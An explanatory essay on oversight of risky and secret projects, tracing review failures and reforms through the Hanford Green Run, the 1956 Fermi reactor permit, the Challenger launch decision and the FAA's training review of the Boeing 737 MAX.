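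The Green Run became public in February 1986, 36 years after it happened. According to the Advisory Committee, reporters and citizens found references to it in 19,000 pages on Hanford's early years, which the Department of Energy released in response to requests from activists.

The harm was probably very small. The committee estimated 0.04 fatal cancers among the 30,000 people exposed, or about a 4% chance that one person died. Routine operations at Hanford did more harm, releasing about 700,000 curies of iodine between 1945 and 1947, from which the committee expected about 1.6 cases of thyroid cancer among 3,200 people. These figures come from models because nobody can distinguish so few extra cancers from ordinary ones. The damage to trust was easier to see. At a public meeting in 1994, a local farmer pointed out a "death mile" on a map and said that every family there had thyroid problems,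 handicapped children or cancer. The committee doubted that even a good federally funded study could now reassure him. The American Institute of Physics' *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the committee's conclusion that the damage from the secrecy was probably greater than the physical harm from the radiation experiments.

### Cleared outsiders on secret research

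The committee asked for outside reviewers with security clearances, so that secrecy would no longer be a reason to skip review. It did not ask the government to end secret research on people. Clinton responded on 27 March 1997 with a memorandum to federal agencies, *Strengthened Protections for Human Subjects of Classified Research* (Federal Register, 1997). In it, he ordered changes to the Common Rule, the federal policy that requires a panel at each research institution, called an institutional review board, to approve research on human subjects.

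| Subject | The committee's proposal | The 1997 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | From every subject | No waivers for classified research |
| Sponsor | Tell the subject which agency it is | The same, with an exception for minimal-risk studies that could expose intelligence sources or methods |
| Secrecy | Tell the subject that the project is classified | The same, with an explanation of what "classified" means |
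| Review | An independent panel of cleared experts and citizens from outside government | The institution's own board, with at least one cleared member from outside government |
| Records | Permanent | Permanent |

The main retreat is in the row on review. A board approves projects by majority, so a single outsider can lose every vote. To offset this, the memorandum let any member who disagreed with an approval appeal to the head of the sponsoring agency and then to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The director could decide the case or hand it to a new board made up entirely of non-government members with security clearances. The first appeal adds little, because the agency head also had to approve every classified project personally. The second takes the decision out of the agency, which would give a project leader who expected it some reason to answer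 an objection early.

The memorandum gave agencies one year to issue final rules, after which an agency without them could not conduct or support classified research on people. Each agency head also had to report the number of such projects and subjects every year, for publication. These provisions would have given agencies a reason to act, though the memorandum gave nobody the right to enforce it in court. The 1997 documents do not establish whether the agencies carried it out. The rules due by the spring of 1998 and the yearly counts would be evidence that they did. The safeguard was carefully designed, but without that evidence it does not prove that cleared review works.

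The committee had also proposed an independent panel to review secret releases into the environment. It had found that events like the Green Run "could still take place in secret", and that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had kept no records of the releases it reviewed in secret. The government rejected the panel. The Human Radiation Interagency Working Group's *Building Public Trust* argued that a new body for such rare events would add bureaucracy and could hardly match the EPA's enforcement powers. That is a fair objection to a second regulator, but a panel that examines plans beforehand needs much less bureaucracy and enforcement power, as the one at Dugway had shown. The EPA promised to keep a permanent file of its secret reviews and to give Congress information on request.

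## The Fermi reactor permit of 1956 and the law that followed

In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was still withholding its report on the plutonium injections. That year Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the AEC both to encourage the industry and to regulate its safety, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*. The NRC later took over the safety work. In 1956 the AEC's two duties conflicted over a reactor near Detroit.

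The AEC relied on its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of part-time outside experts, for safety advice. The committee's opinion carried great weight because the agency's own hazards staff was new (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984, *Controlling the Atom*). But the committee had no standing in law. The AEC could overrule it, and nobody had to publish what it wrote.

### The reactor and the committee's letter

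In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a consortium led by Walker Cisler of the utility Detroit Edison, applied to build a 100-megawatt plant at Lagoona Beach on Lake Erie. The site was 29 miles south of Detroit and 30 miles north of Toledo. The company named the plant after Enrico Fermi.

The design was a *fast breeder*. Most reactors slow their neutrons with water or graphite, but a fast reactor does not. Its spare neutrons turn ordinary uranium into plutonium, so it makes at least as much fuel as it burns. Liquid sodium carries the heat away, and it can burn or explode if it touches air or water.

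The committee worried most about how the reactor would respond to heat. In a stable reactor, a rise in temperature lowers *k*, the reproduction factor that Fermi had tracked in Chicago. Roughly:

*k* = *k*₀ + α × Δ*T*

Here *k*₀ is the value of *k* before heating, Δ*T* is the rise in temperature, and α is the temperature coefficient. As a made-up example, suppose a disturbance raises *k* to 1.001. If α is −0.00001 per degree, a rise of 100 degrees brings *k* back to 1 and the power stops growing. If α is +0.00001, the same rise increases *k* to 1.002. After a rise of 550 degrees, *k* reaches 1.0065, and delayed neutrons no longer slow the reaction. A generation of neutrons in a fast reactor lasts less than a millionth of a second, so no operator could then respond in time.

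EBR-I, the AEC's small experimental breeder in Idaho, had shown a positive coefficient under some conditions. On 29 November 1955, during a test that the scientists knew might melt the fuel, the operator misunderstood an order and used slow controls. The chief scientist noticed and hit the fast shutdown. The incident lasted two seconds, but part of the core melted. Analysts later blamed fuel rods that had bowed in the heat.

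The Safeguards Committee sent its conclusions on the Fermi plant to the AEC on 6 June 1956. It knew of no facts showing that the reactor would be unsafe at Lagoona Beach, but it found "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the plant could run there without endangering the public. It doubted that research would settle the matter before the planned start in 1959 or 1960 unless the AEC did much more. It asked for experiments on the temperature coefficient, studies of whether melted fuel could collect into a new critical mass, and better evidence that the building would contain an accident. It also wanted the AEC to put more effort into EBR-II, a larger experimental breeder still being designed, which was the nearest thing to a prototype.

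All the members accepted this wording, but their confidence varied. Harvey Brooks of Harvard, one of the optimists, put his at about 95% and said some colleagues' was as low as 50%. He thought the committee should take the most cautious view and leave the commissioners to decide what chance of an accident they would accept. In a further letter he argued for a prototype because new technology always produced surprises, many of them "matters of apparently trivial detail" that could still affect safety.

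### Who saw the letter

In mid-June Harold Price, who ran the AEC's licensing division, gave the company a copy of the committee's letter. Congress did not get a copy and learned of the letter on 29 June, when Commissioner Thomas Murray read its conclusions to a House subcommittee to argue for more research money. Murray also told Senator Clinton Anderson about the letter that day. Anderson chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which the AEC was legally required to keep "fully and currently informed".

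Anderson asked for the full text. The AEC sent it on 13 July with a request to treat it as "administratively confidential", and the Joint Committee sent it back the same day rather than accept it on those terms. The AEC also refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy. It then told the Joint Committee that it had only requested confidentiality, not required it, but got no answer.

The commissioners feared that advisers would write less frankly if outsiders could read their advice. Price added that the letter would mislead anyone who read it alone, because his staff and the committee usually argued over a design until both were satisfied. These are fair reasons for keeping a draft private but weak ones for keeping a unanimous finding from Congress when the applicant already has it. The commissioners seem to have learned that the company had a copy only in October, when Price explained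 that he had assumed they knew. The AEC then released the letter and conceded that its request for confidentiality "was a mistake".

Compton had kept his reviewers in Chicago ignorant of the project, whereas the Fermi reactor's reviewers examined the plans and gave the commissioners their opinion, which the commissioners were legally free to reject. The AEC bypassed review afterwards, when it tried to keep the finding from the people who could have challenged its decision. It only partly succeeded, because Anderson, thanks to Murray, knew the substance of the finding a month before the permit was issued. Without Murray, the Joint Committee might not have heard of the letter until construction had begun.

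### A permit to build but not to run

The commissioners voted on 1 August. Murray asked the Safeguards Committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, whether its view had changed. McCullough said it had not, and Murray voted against the permit. The other three voted for it and refused to mention the split in the press release. The AEC issued the permit on 4 August, in time for a ground-breaking ceremony on 8 August. The company had picked that date more than a month before the Safeguards Committee met, and the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, had told Congress in June that he would attend. Refusing the permit would have embarrassed him, though this doesn't prove that he had already made up his mind.

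The Commission argued that the permit let the company build the reactor but not run it. The company would need a separate licence to operate it, and had promised to carry out many of the tests the committee wanted. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit until an applicant had met reasonable safety requirements, but said that waiting might delay "a very important program". McCullough, whose opinion carries weight because he had signed the letter, told his colleagues that the Commission had not gone against their advice.

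Three trade unions, among them the United Automobile Workers, objected and obtained the first public hearing on the safety of an American reactor. It ran from January to August 1957. Price warned AEC consultants that testifying voluntarily might break conflict-of-interest laws, and no nuclear expert volunteered to testify for the unions. Their lawyer, Benjamin Sigal, instead questioned four members of the Safeguards Committee, all of whom stood by the June letter. Midway through the hearing, the AEC signed a contract to give the company up to $4.45 million in research help for the project, while its commissioners were still judging whether the project should go ahead.

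The unions also argued that a company that had spent a fortune on a reactor would put irresistible pressure on the Commission to let it operate. The plant was expected to cost $43 million, and building continued throughout the case. The Commission replied that the company was taking the risk "with its eyes wide open". An appeals court sided with the unions in 1960, by two votes to one, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961). It held that Congress had intended a step-by-step procedure, in which the AEC could wait to make its definitive safety finding until the company applied to operate. The Court left the reactor's safety for the AEC to judge, and said it could not assume the agency would exceed its powers when that time came. According to Mazuzan and Walker, Justice William Brennan reasoned that engineers might solve existing problems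 during construction. Justice William Douglas, one of two dissenters, replied that "the momentum is on the side of the applicant" once a company has spent millions.

The later review partly bears out the Commission. In its *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962), the Safeguards Committee wrote that a "considerable body of data" had removed its reservations. The data came from a British and a Soviet fast reactor, new cores in EBR-I and other research. But the committee cleared the plant only up to 1 megawatt of heat, against 200 at full power, and the working reactors it listed did not include EBR-II, whose results Brooks had wanted before any decision on operation. The members were also judging a plant that already existed. Nothing in their letter suggests that the money already spent swayed them, though such a letter would be unlikely to show it.

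### The law of 1957

Anderson wanted to make the AEC's licensing more open, and the AEC wanted a law that would cover companies for up to $500 million of accident damage beyond what private insurers would pay. General Electric had said it would stop work on a large reactor in Illinois without such a law. An AEC study published in March 1957 estimated that, in the worst case it considered, an accident about 30 miles from a major city could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. Experts who were willing to guess put the yearly chance of a major release at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion per reactor, but the study said these figures had "no demonstrable basis in fact".

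Anderson attached his reforms to the insurance bill, and the AEC accepted them to get the insurance. President Eisenhower signed the law on 2 September 1957. It made four changes:

- The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards became a statutory body, which the AEC could no longer abolish or reshape as it liked.
- The committee had to review every application for a power reactor or a test reactor.
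- The AEC had to publish the committee's reports, except for classified material.
- The AEC had to hold a public hearing on each application.

AEC officials had opposed all this. They predicted delay, extra work and less candid reports, and Commissioner Willard Libby feared that good people would leave the committee. The committee's members had some sympathy with these concerns. When McCullough polled them in late 1956, they agreed to give the Joint Committee the reports it had requested, but most did not want this to become routine.

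The committee was reporting under the new law by November 1957, when it reviewed a test reactor in Ohio in *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)* (1957). Its members could still be blunt. Before anyone had formally submitted the plan to them, they told the AEC in *Proposed Nuclear Power Reactor for the City of Piqua, Ohio* (1958) that they tentatively considered the site "not a suitable one". This was a short preliminary letter, so it is only slight evidence of how frankly they wrote for publication.

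Under the law, the commissioners could still overrule the committee, but they now had to do so publicly. Representative Chet Holifield proposed that an adverse report should prevent the AEC from issuing a licence, but the House overwhelmingly rejected the idea. Anderson had also considered moving regulation to a separate agency. The AEC argued that a new industry needed a single body to balance safety against growth, and that a separate regulator would struggle to recruit good scientists. According to the NRC's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (2024), Congress left both promotion and regulation with the AEC until the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which created the NRC.

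### The fuel melts, 1966

On 5 October 1966, while the Fermi reactor was running well below full power, a loose zirconium plate blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core. Fuel in two assemblies partly melted, and the operators shut the reactor down. Radioactive material reached the containment building, but no dangerous amount escaped and nobody was hurt. The plant did not run again until 1970, and it closed for good in 1972.

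The plate that caused the meltdown was one of several that the designers had added late, below the core, as protection in case fuel melted.

In 1956 the committee had asked what melted fuel would do and whether the building would hold, but it expected trouble from the temperature coefficient rather than from a loose piece of metal. Brooks came much closer with his warning about trivial details. A prototype might have exposed the fault, but only if it had contained the same plates, and prototypes tend to lack late additions like these. The mild outcome doesn't settle the old argument about containment, because two damaged assemblies put little strain on the building.

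### Reviewing secret reactors

The AEC could not publish a report or hold a public hearing on a nuclear submarine's reactor, but the Safeguards Committee still reviewed naval reactors. Its members held security clearances and their review was part of the work, so compartmentation did not exclude them. The Navy's designers could show them the classified design and hazard analysis in a closed meeting and answer their questions. The committee then gave written advice to the officials responsible.

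The 1997 memorandum on classified human research also relied on cleared reviewers, but secrecy makes such reviews hard to judge. Outsiders can't read most of what the committee wrote about naval reactors, so they can't tell how often it objected or how the Navy responded. The naval reviews therefore show that secret work can go before an independent body, but they provide much less evidence of how well that body did its job.

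Another approach is to make less of the work secret. At the Fermi hearing, the unions asked for 73 classified documents. Three of their four lawyers had no clearance and refused to apply for one, arguing that the AEC had already shared the material with private companies. The AEC denied them access but reviewed each document, and Mazuzan and Walker report that it declassified 58 in whole or in part. Of the 15 it withheld, 12 contained British information. Under the AEC's rules, the parties also had to avoid secret evidence where they could and substitute unclassified statements. The final record had 3,919 pages of transcript and 457 pages of written testimony, none of it classified.

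## The Challenger launch decision, 1986

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Military secrecy was not to blame, since NASA had publicised the flight, whose crew included a schoolteacher. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the shuttle's two booster rockets. President Reagan appointed a commission to investigate, led by William Rogers, a former secretary of state. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against going ahead. The officials who gave final approval did not know this, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986).

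### Four levels of review

Before each launch NASA held a Flight Readiness Review, which passed information up through four levels.

| Level | Who | What they were supposed to learn | What they knew about the joint seals |
|---|---|---|---|
| IV | Contractors, including Thiokol | Whether their own hardware was fit to fly, which they certified in writing | Years of damage, and their engineers' opposition to this launch |
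| III | Project managers at NASA centres, including Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project | What the contractors had certified, and any problems with the hardware | The damage, and Thiokol's first recommendation not to launch |
| II | The shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich | Whether every part of the shuttle was ready, and any critical problem | Some past damage, described as acceptable |
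| I | The head of space flight at NASA headquarters, Jesse Moore | The same, before he approved the flight | Some past damage, described as acceptable |

The Level I review took place about two weeks before launch. A Mission Management Team then took charge for the last 48 hours, and its members were supposed to report any new concern. This was a standing review body with approval required at the top, but each level relied heavily on reports from the level below. If the project managers had dismissed a problem, everyone above them was likely to miss it. The reviews for this flight produced several inches of paper, none of which mentioned the seals.

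### The joint and the cold

Each booster was a steel tube that workers assembled at the launch site by stacking four fuel-filled segments. The segments met at "field joints", where a tongue on the upper segment fitted into a groove on the lower one. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint to seal it, and putty shielded them from the burning fuel. At ignition, the pressure was supposed to push the putty outwards, compress the air in front of it and force the first O-ring into the gap, with the second ring as a backup.

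Thiokol's designers expected the pressure to close the joint. A 1977 test showed that the pressure instead bent the metal so that the gap widened just as the rings had to seal it. On Challenger the gap took about 0.6 seconds to open fully. Boisjoly, a Thiokol seal specialist, thought a ring would probably seal in the first 0.17 seconds, but was much less confident about the next 0.16 seconds.

A compressed O-ring has to spring back quickly to fill a widening gap, and cold rubber springs back slowly. In 1985 Thiokol compressed O-rings between metal plates, then drew the plates apart about as fast as a real joint opens. At 100°F (38°C) the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F (10°C) it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. The results showed that a cold seal would depend almost entirely on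 gas pressure arriving in time to push the ring into place. They did not prove that a cold joint would leak, because the test did not include that pressure. The Rogers Commission calculated that parts of Challenger's joints were at about 28°F (−2°C) at launch.

### How damage became acceptable

Leon Ray was an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. After seeing the 1977 results, he called leaving the design alone "unacceptable". Thiokol disagreed, and the basic design stayed, with larger O-rings and thicker shims. The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the rings. When gas burned a ring on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, Marshall did not report the damage to the Level I review for the next flight.

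In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened. It reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1", which meant a single failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such a part, so headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Many managers went on treating the second ring as a working backup.

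More damage appeared in February 1984. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had held in the laboratory. NASA accepted this narrow margin as a reason to keep flying. In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch until then, and hot gas got past the first ring in two field joints. Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made this more likely and that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". An engineer's account in the Online Ethics Center's *Early Evidence of a Temperature Effect* confirms that reviewers accepted these conclusions and certified the next flight. The Level I reviewers heard that the damage was acceptable but nothing about temperature.

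In April 1985 the first ring in another joint, at the rocket's nozzle, never sealed. It lost 0.171 inches of rubber, when the forecast maximum was 0.070, and the gas also damaged the second ring. Mulloy imposed a *launch constraint*, NASA's designation for a safety problem serious enough to justify not launching. He waived it for six flights in a row, and again for Challenger. NASA's rules required his office to tell Level II about the constraint, but neither Aldrich nor Moore heard of it.

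Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that a constraint obliged him to present the latest data at each readiness review and show that the damage was within past experience. By his account, waiving a constraint was less reckless than it sounds. The constraint also concerned the nozzle joint, whereas Challenger was lost because a field joint failed. But Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked why such a bad forecast for one joint had not made him doubt the forecast for the other. Mulloy replied that his team had traced the nozzle damage to a weak leak test and had raised the test pressure. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and both NASA and Thiokol knew that hot gas reached the rings through such holes.

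### The night of 27 January

The forecast temperature for the next morning's launch was about 26°F (−3°C). In a first conference call at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol raised its concern about the cold. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, thought the company was recommending a delay and advised his superior, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Aldrich. Reinartz, who was also Mulloy's superior, thought Thiokol was only raising questions. He later confirmed that he had himself decided not to take the matter to Level II.

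A second conference between Thiokol in Utah, Marshall, and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida began at 8:45 p.m. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer. That was the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown, and nobody had calculated the temperature at which the seals would fail.

The NASA managers attacked the reasoning, pointing out that hot gas had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to explain the damage. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had left far more soot, but when they asked him to quantify his concern, he could not. Mulloy said that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" but would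 not launch against the contractor's advice.

The argument about temperature turned on two flights, but the whole flight record was more informative. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 of the 24 earlier flights. Four of the 23 had launched with joints below 65°F, and all four had damage in a field joint. Only three of the 19 warmer flights did. If temperature made no difference, chance would put all four cold flights among the seven damaged ones about once in 250 times. The higher leak-test pressure complicates the comparison, because all four cold flights came after NASA introduced it in field joints. Among the 15 flights from then on, the count is still four out of four against two out of 11, which would happen by chance about once in 90 times. (The 65°F dividing line comes from hindsight, so these odds are somewhat flattering. The latest cold flight had also landed only days earlier,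 and its damage was not yet in Marshall's tracking system.)

Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the discussion lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and one other manager decided to recommend the launch. They reasoned that the first ring could lose three times as much rubber as it ever had and still seal. If it didn't seal, they expected the second ring to hold, although NASA had formally stopped relying on that ring in 1982.

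Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to prove to Marshall that its rocket was ready. That night he and his colleagues had tried to prove that it would fail, and they couldn't. This reversal probably mattered more than any single remark. The engineers had evidence that the cold was dangerous but no proof that it would be fatal, so the decision depended on which side had to prove its case.

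Kilminster read out the new recommendation at about 11 p.m. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, had argued with Mulloy and Reinartz during the break and continued after the call. He asked how NASA could accept a launch below 40°F, the lower limit in the motor's specification. Mulloy said the limit applied to the fuel's average temperature. McDonald called this "asinine", because so much fuel would hardly cool even in extreme cold.

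Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 p.m. They discussed the rough seas facing the booster recovery ships but did not mention the O-rings. At 5 a.m. they told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that the matter was settled. Lucas was not in the chain of command for the launch and told nobody above him. The Mission Management Team met at 9 a.m. and apparently did not discuss the seals.

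Aldrich, Moore, the launch director and the head of Kennedy all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched had he known. His statement is believable, even though he made it after the disaster, because even Hardy had refused to overrule the contractor.

### The missing safety staff

Nobody invited a safety engineer to the telephone conference, and the Mission Management Team had no safety representative. After many hours of testimony, the Rogers Commission noticed that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff.

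NASA's safety staff were few and badly placed. The chief engineer, who was responsible for safety, had 20 people. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's safety and reliability, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director whose department developed the hardware. The reliability and quality office had the O-ring data but never analysed the trend. Its head admitted afterwards that the trend "jumps off the page" when the data are properly assembled.

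Two advisory panels might also have helped. One, which Congress created after the Apollo fire of 1967, covered so many subjects that it apparently never looked at the joint. The other dealt specifically with crew safety, but it lapsed after its chairman retired in 1981.

### Misconduct or routine

The commission blamed a flawed decision process under relentless pressure to fly more often. It criticised a "propensity of management at Marshall to contain potentially serious problems", and concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to please a major customer. According to Marshall's own history, *Power to Explore*, the commission found a failure to prevent a predictable accident.

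Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had largely followed NASA's rules and had not knowingly endangered the crew to keep to a schedule. Over several years, engineers and managers had come to accept more and more O-ring damage, which she called the *normalization of deviance*. Each time they found a burned O-ring, they analysed it, concluded that there was still a margin, and flew again. After each safe return, they treated that amount of damage as normal and judged the next case against it. Vaughan argued that *structural secrecy* kept others from correcting them, because each level of management received a shorter summary than the level below and had to trust the specialists' conclusions.

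Much of the commission's evidence supports her. Thiokol's engineers had called the damage acceptable in earlier reviews. Marshall did not classify it as an anomaly, so it never reached Aldrich through the anomaly reporting system. In 1983 NASA stopped requiring project managers to report most safety problems to Level II, a change the safety director at the Johnson Space Center had proposed to streamline the system. In August 1985 Thiokol briefed headquarters on the seals, calling the lack of a good backup in the field joint "most critical" but advising that flying was safe in the meantime. A project trying to deceive its reviewers would have been unlikely to put that on a chart. The commission thought that Moore had been misled about the seals but not "intentionally deceived".

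Her account fits the last evening less well. Mulloy said he did not tell Aldrich because the matter belonged to Level III and broke no launch rule. But Lovingood, who worked in the same office under the same rules, thought Aldrich should know and advised Reinartz to tell him, so Reinartz had a choice. Failing to report the launch constraint also broke a written rule. Neither fact proves that anyone knowingly accepted a serious risk to the crew, and the men who kept quiet seem to have believed that the joint would hold.

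If the managers' conduct was the main cause, NASA could replace them and protect engineers who object. If Vaughan is right, conscientious successors would accept the same O-ring damage for the same reasons, and engineers would not use a confidential complaint channel until the night before launch. NASA would then need people outside the project who could see the original data and ask why hot gas kept burning a ring it should never touch. Under either explanation, it would help to require that any contractor's objection reach Level I, even if the contractor later withdraws it. It would also help to require people in such decisions to take a stand on the record, an idea in the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. Boisjoly might have stayed silent when Reinartz asked a general question, but he could hardly have stayed silent if someone had asked for his vote.

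### The safety office and Columbia

The commission called for a strong central safety authority and a working panel on shuttle operations. Later in 1986 NASA created a headquarters safety office under an associate administrator who reported directly to the head of the agency. This gave safety staff a senior representative outside the shuttle programme.

In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which Vaughan advised, found that the safety office did not provide what the Rogers Commission had intended. The office's head had no direct authority over safety work across the agency, and that work was still funded by the programmes and centres it was supposed to check. The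 board recommended a separate technical authority, funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. This authority would decide on every waiver of a technical requirement, so project managers would no longer be able to grant waivers for their own hardware.

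## The Boeing 737 MAX and the regulator's pilot-training evaluators

Thiokol's objection to the Challenger launch never reached the officials who gave final approval. With the Boeing 737 MAX, the crucial fact reached only one of the two groups that needed it at the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Two of the airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

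Most of the public evidence about who told whom what comes from the statement of facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, which Boeing signed in January 2021 to put off a criminal trial. Boeing admitted that the statement was true and promised not to contradict it. Much of the statement concerns two Boeing pilots, who are not named and were not parties to the agreement.

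### What MCAS did

Boeing began developing the MAX in 2011 to compete with a rival's new, more fuel-efficient airliner. The MAX's larger engines saved fuel but changed its aerodynamics. In a *high-speed wind-up turn*, a sharp corkscrew at about 0.6 to 0.8 times the speed of sound, the nose tended to rise. Airline pilots would not expect to fly such a turn with passengers on board, but it counted for certification, and the FAA could have found the aircraft unfit because of the nose's tendency to rise.

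Boeing's solution was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which brought the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. At first, MCAS could operate only in that turn.

Boeing later extended MCAS to activate at speeds from Mach 0.2 to 0.8 whenever the aircraft registered a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Airliners fly at the lower speeds mainly around take-off and landing, when they are close to the ground. A false reading had the same effect as a true one, so a faulty sensor could now set off MCAS on an ordinary flight.

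After the first crash, Boeing told airlines in a bulletin that false data could drive the nose down for up to 10 seconds at a time. The pilot could stop and reverse the movement with a switch, but it could start again five seconds after he let go. This would continue until the crew turned off the system that moved the stabiliser. *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts* (Ryan, Babu and colleagues, 2024) quotes the bulletin. Relatives of people who died filed it because they wanted the court to adopt a fuller account than the one Boeing and the prosecutors had agreed. The filing is advocacy, though it takes much of its technical material from a 2020 report by a House of Representatives committee.

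### The group that set pilot training

The Aircraft Evaluation Group, which set pilot training, reported to different managers than the FAA's airworthiness staff did. It compared the MAX with the previous model, the 737 Next Generation, and chose one of five levels of "differences training", from A, the least demanding, to E. It published the level in a Flight Standardization Board report, along with information that Boeing had to include in manuals and training material for U.S. airlines. If the group left a system out of this report, pilots might never read about that system.

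Boeing wanted Level B training, a short computer course, rather than Level D, which required a full-flight simulator. Prosecutors put Boeing's saving at $243.6 million, based on the company's estimate of what simulator training would have cost it. CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA* puts the possible cost to Boeing at up to $1 million per aircraft.

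Boeing divided the work similarly. Its Flight Technical Team, led by the chief technical pilot, was responsible for giving the Evaluation Group everything relevant to its report. A separate Boeing team dealt with the FAA's airworthiness staff. These groups learned of the extension at very different times.

| Group | Task | When it learned that MCAS worked at low speed |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's engineers | Designed the change | At the time |
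| FAA airworthiness staff | Decided whether the MAX met the standards | When Boeing disclosed it (the statement gives no date) |
| Boeing's Flight Technical Team | Informed the Evaluation Group | 15 November 2016 |
| FAA Aircraft Evaluation Group | Set pilot training | After the first crash, on 29 October 2018 |
| Airline pilots | Flew the aircraft | After the first crash |

### From the first briefing to the manuals

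In June 2015 the chief technical pilot and other Boeing employees told the Evaluation Group that MCAS could operate only in a high-speed wind-up turn, which was true at the time. Boeing then extended MCAS to operate in other conditions. On 16 August 2016 the group provisionally chose Level B training without knowing about the change. The chief technical pilot told colleagues that the approval assumed "no significant systems changes to the airplane".

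He knew that a late change could put that decision at risk. On 10 November, he wrote to colleagues about another part of the flight controls and reminded them that the programme's managers had told them not to create any differences from the older model. He wrote that telling the regulators about a difference at that stage would be "a huge threat" to Level B.

Five days later, he noticed MCAS operating at low speed while he was flying a MAX simulator. He wrote to the second pilot that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The second pilot replied that it was not a lie, because nobody had told them. A senior engineer confirmed that MCAS could operate outside the high-speed turn and suggested specialists who could tell him more.

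Soon after the simulator session, a member of the Evaluation Group asked the chief technical pilot about it, and he did not mention the change. The group sent Boeing a draft of its report on 17 November. Boeing returned it on 22 November with his request to delete references to MCAS because, he said, the software worked only outside normal flying conditions. He repeated the request in January 2017. The group agreed, and on 5 July it published a report that required only Level B and omitted MCAS. The pilots' team had meanwhile sent airlines drafts of the report, manuals and training material, all of which also omitted it.

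Until 15 November 2016, the group's ignorance fits Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy. The engineers who extended MCAS had not told the pilots responsible for briefing the group. The two pilots' private messages are good evidence of this, since they had no reason to feign surprise to each other. Boeing admits that after that date the two pilots deliberately withheld the change from the group to protect Level B. They had nearly eight months to correct the group before it published its report.

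The FAA's airworthiness staff evidently did not tell the Evaluation Group either, perhaps because each office relied on Boeing to brief the other. Companies should not be able to choose which part of a regulator learns an awkward fact, but they easily can when its offices don't share information.

The group learned of the extension only after the first crash. By then the second pilot had become chief technical pilot. According to the statement, he told the group that he had not known about it before. He also caused Boeing to give a presentation saying the company and the group had "discussed and agreed" to remove MCAS from the report. They had, but the presentation left out the messages and did not mention that the group had agreed based on false information.

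### How much the omission explains

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after take-off, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after take-off on 10 March 2019, killing 157. MCAS had activated on both flights. A lack of pilot training, a dangerous design and a poor safety assessment may each have contributed, but the charge against Boeing concerned only what it told the training evaluators.

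The design was dangerous because MCAS could repeatedly act on false data. Press reports after the first crash said that MCAS relied on a single sensor and was too powerful. An alert for disagreement between the angle-of-attack readings was supposed to work on every MAX. Ryan and colleagues write that it worked only on planes whose airlines had bought an optional indicator, which were fewer than 20% of the fleet.

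The safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board later observed that Boeing had not allowed for the many other warnings that would distract them. In a simulator in late 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds, long enough for a catastrophe in real flight. A crew that slow would face a full 10-second push instead of stopping it less than halfway through. The test took place before Boeing extended MCAS, so it does not show how pilots would have handled the final version. But the result was a clear reason to doubt the four-second figure, and according to the families' filing, Boeing did not share the result with the FAA.

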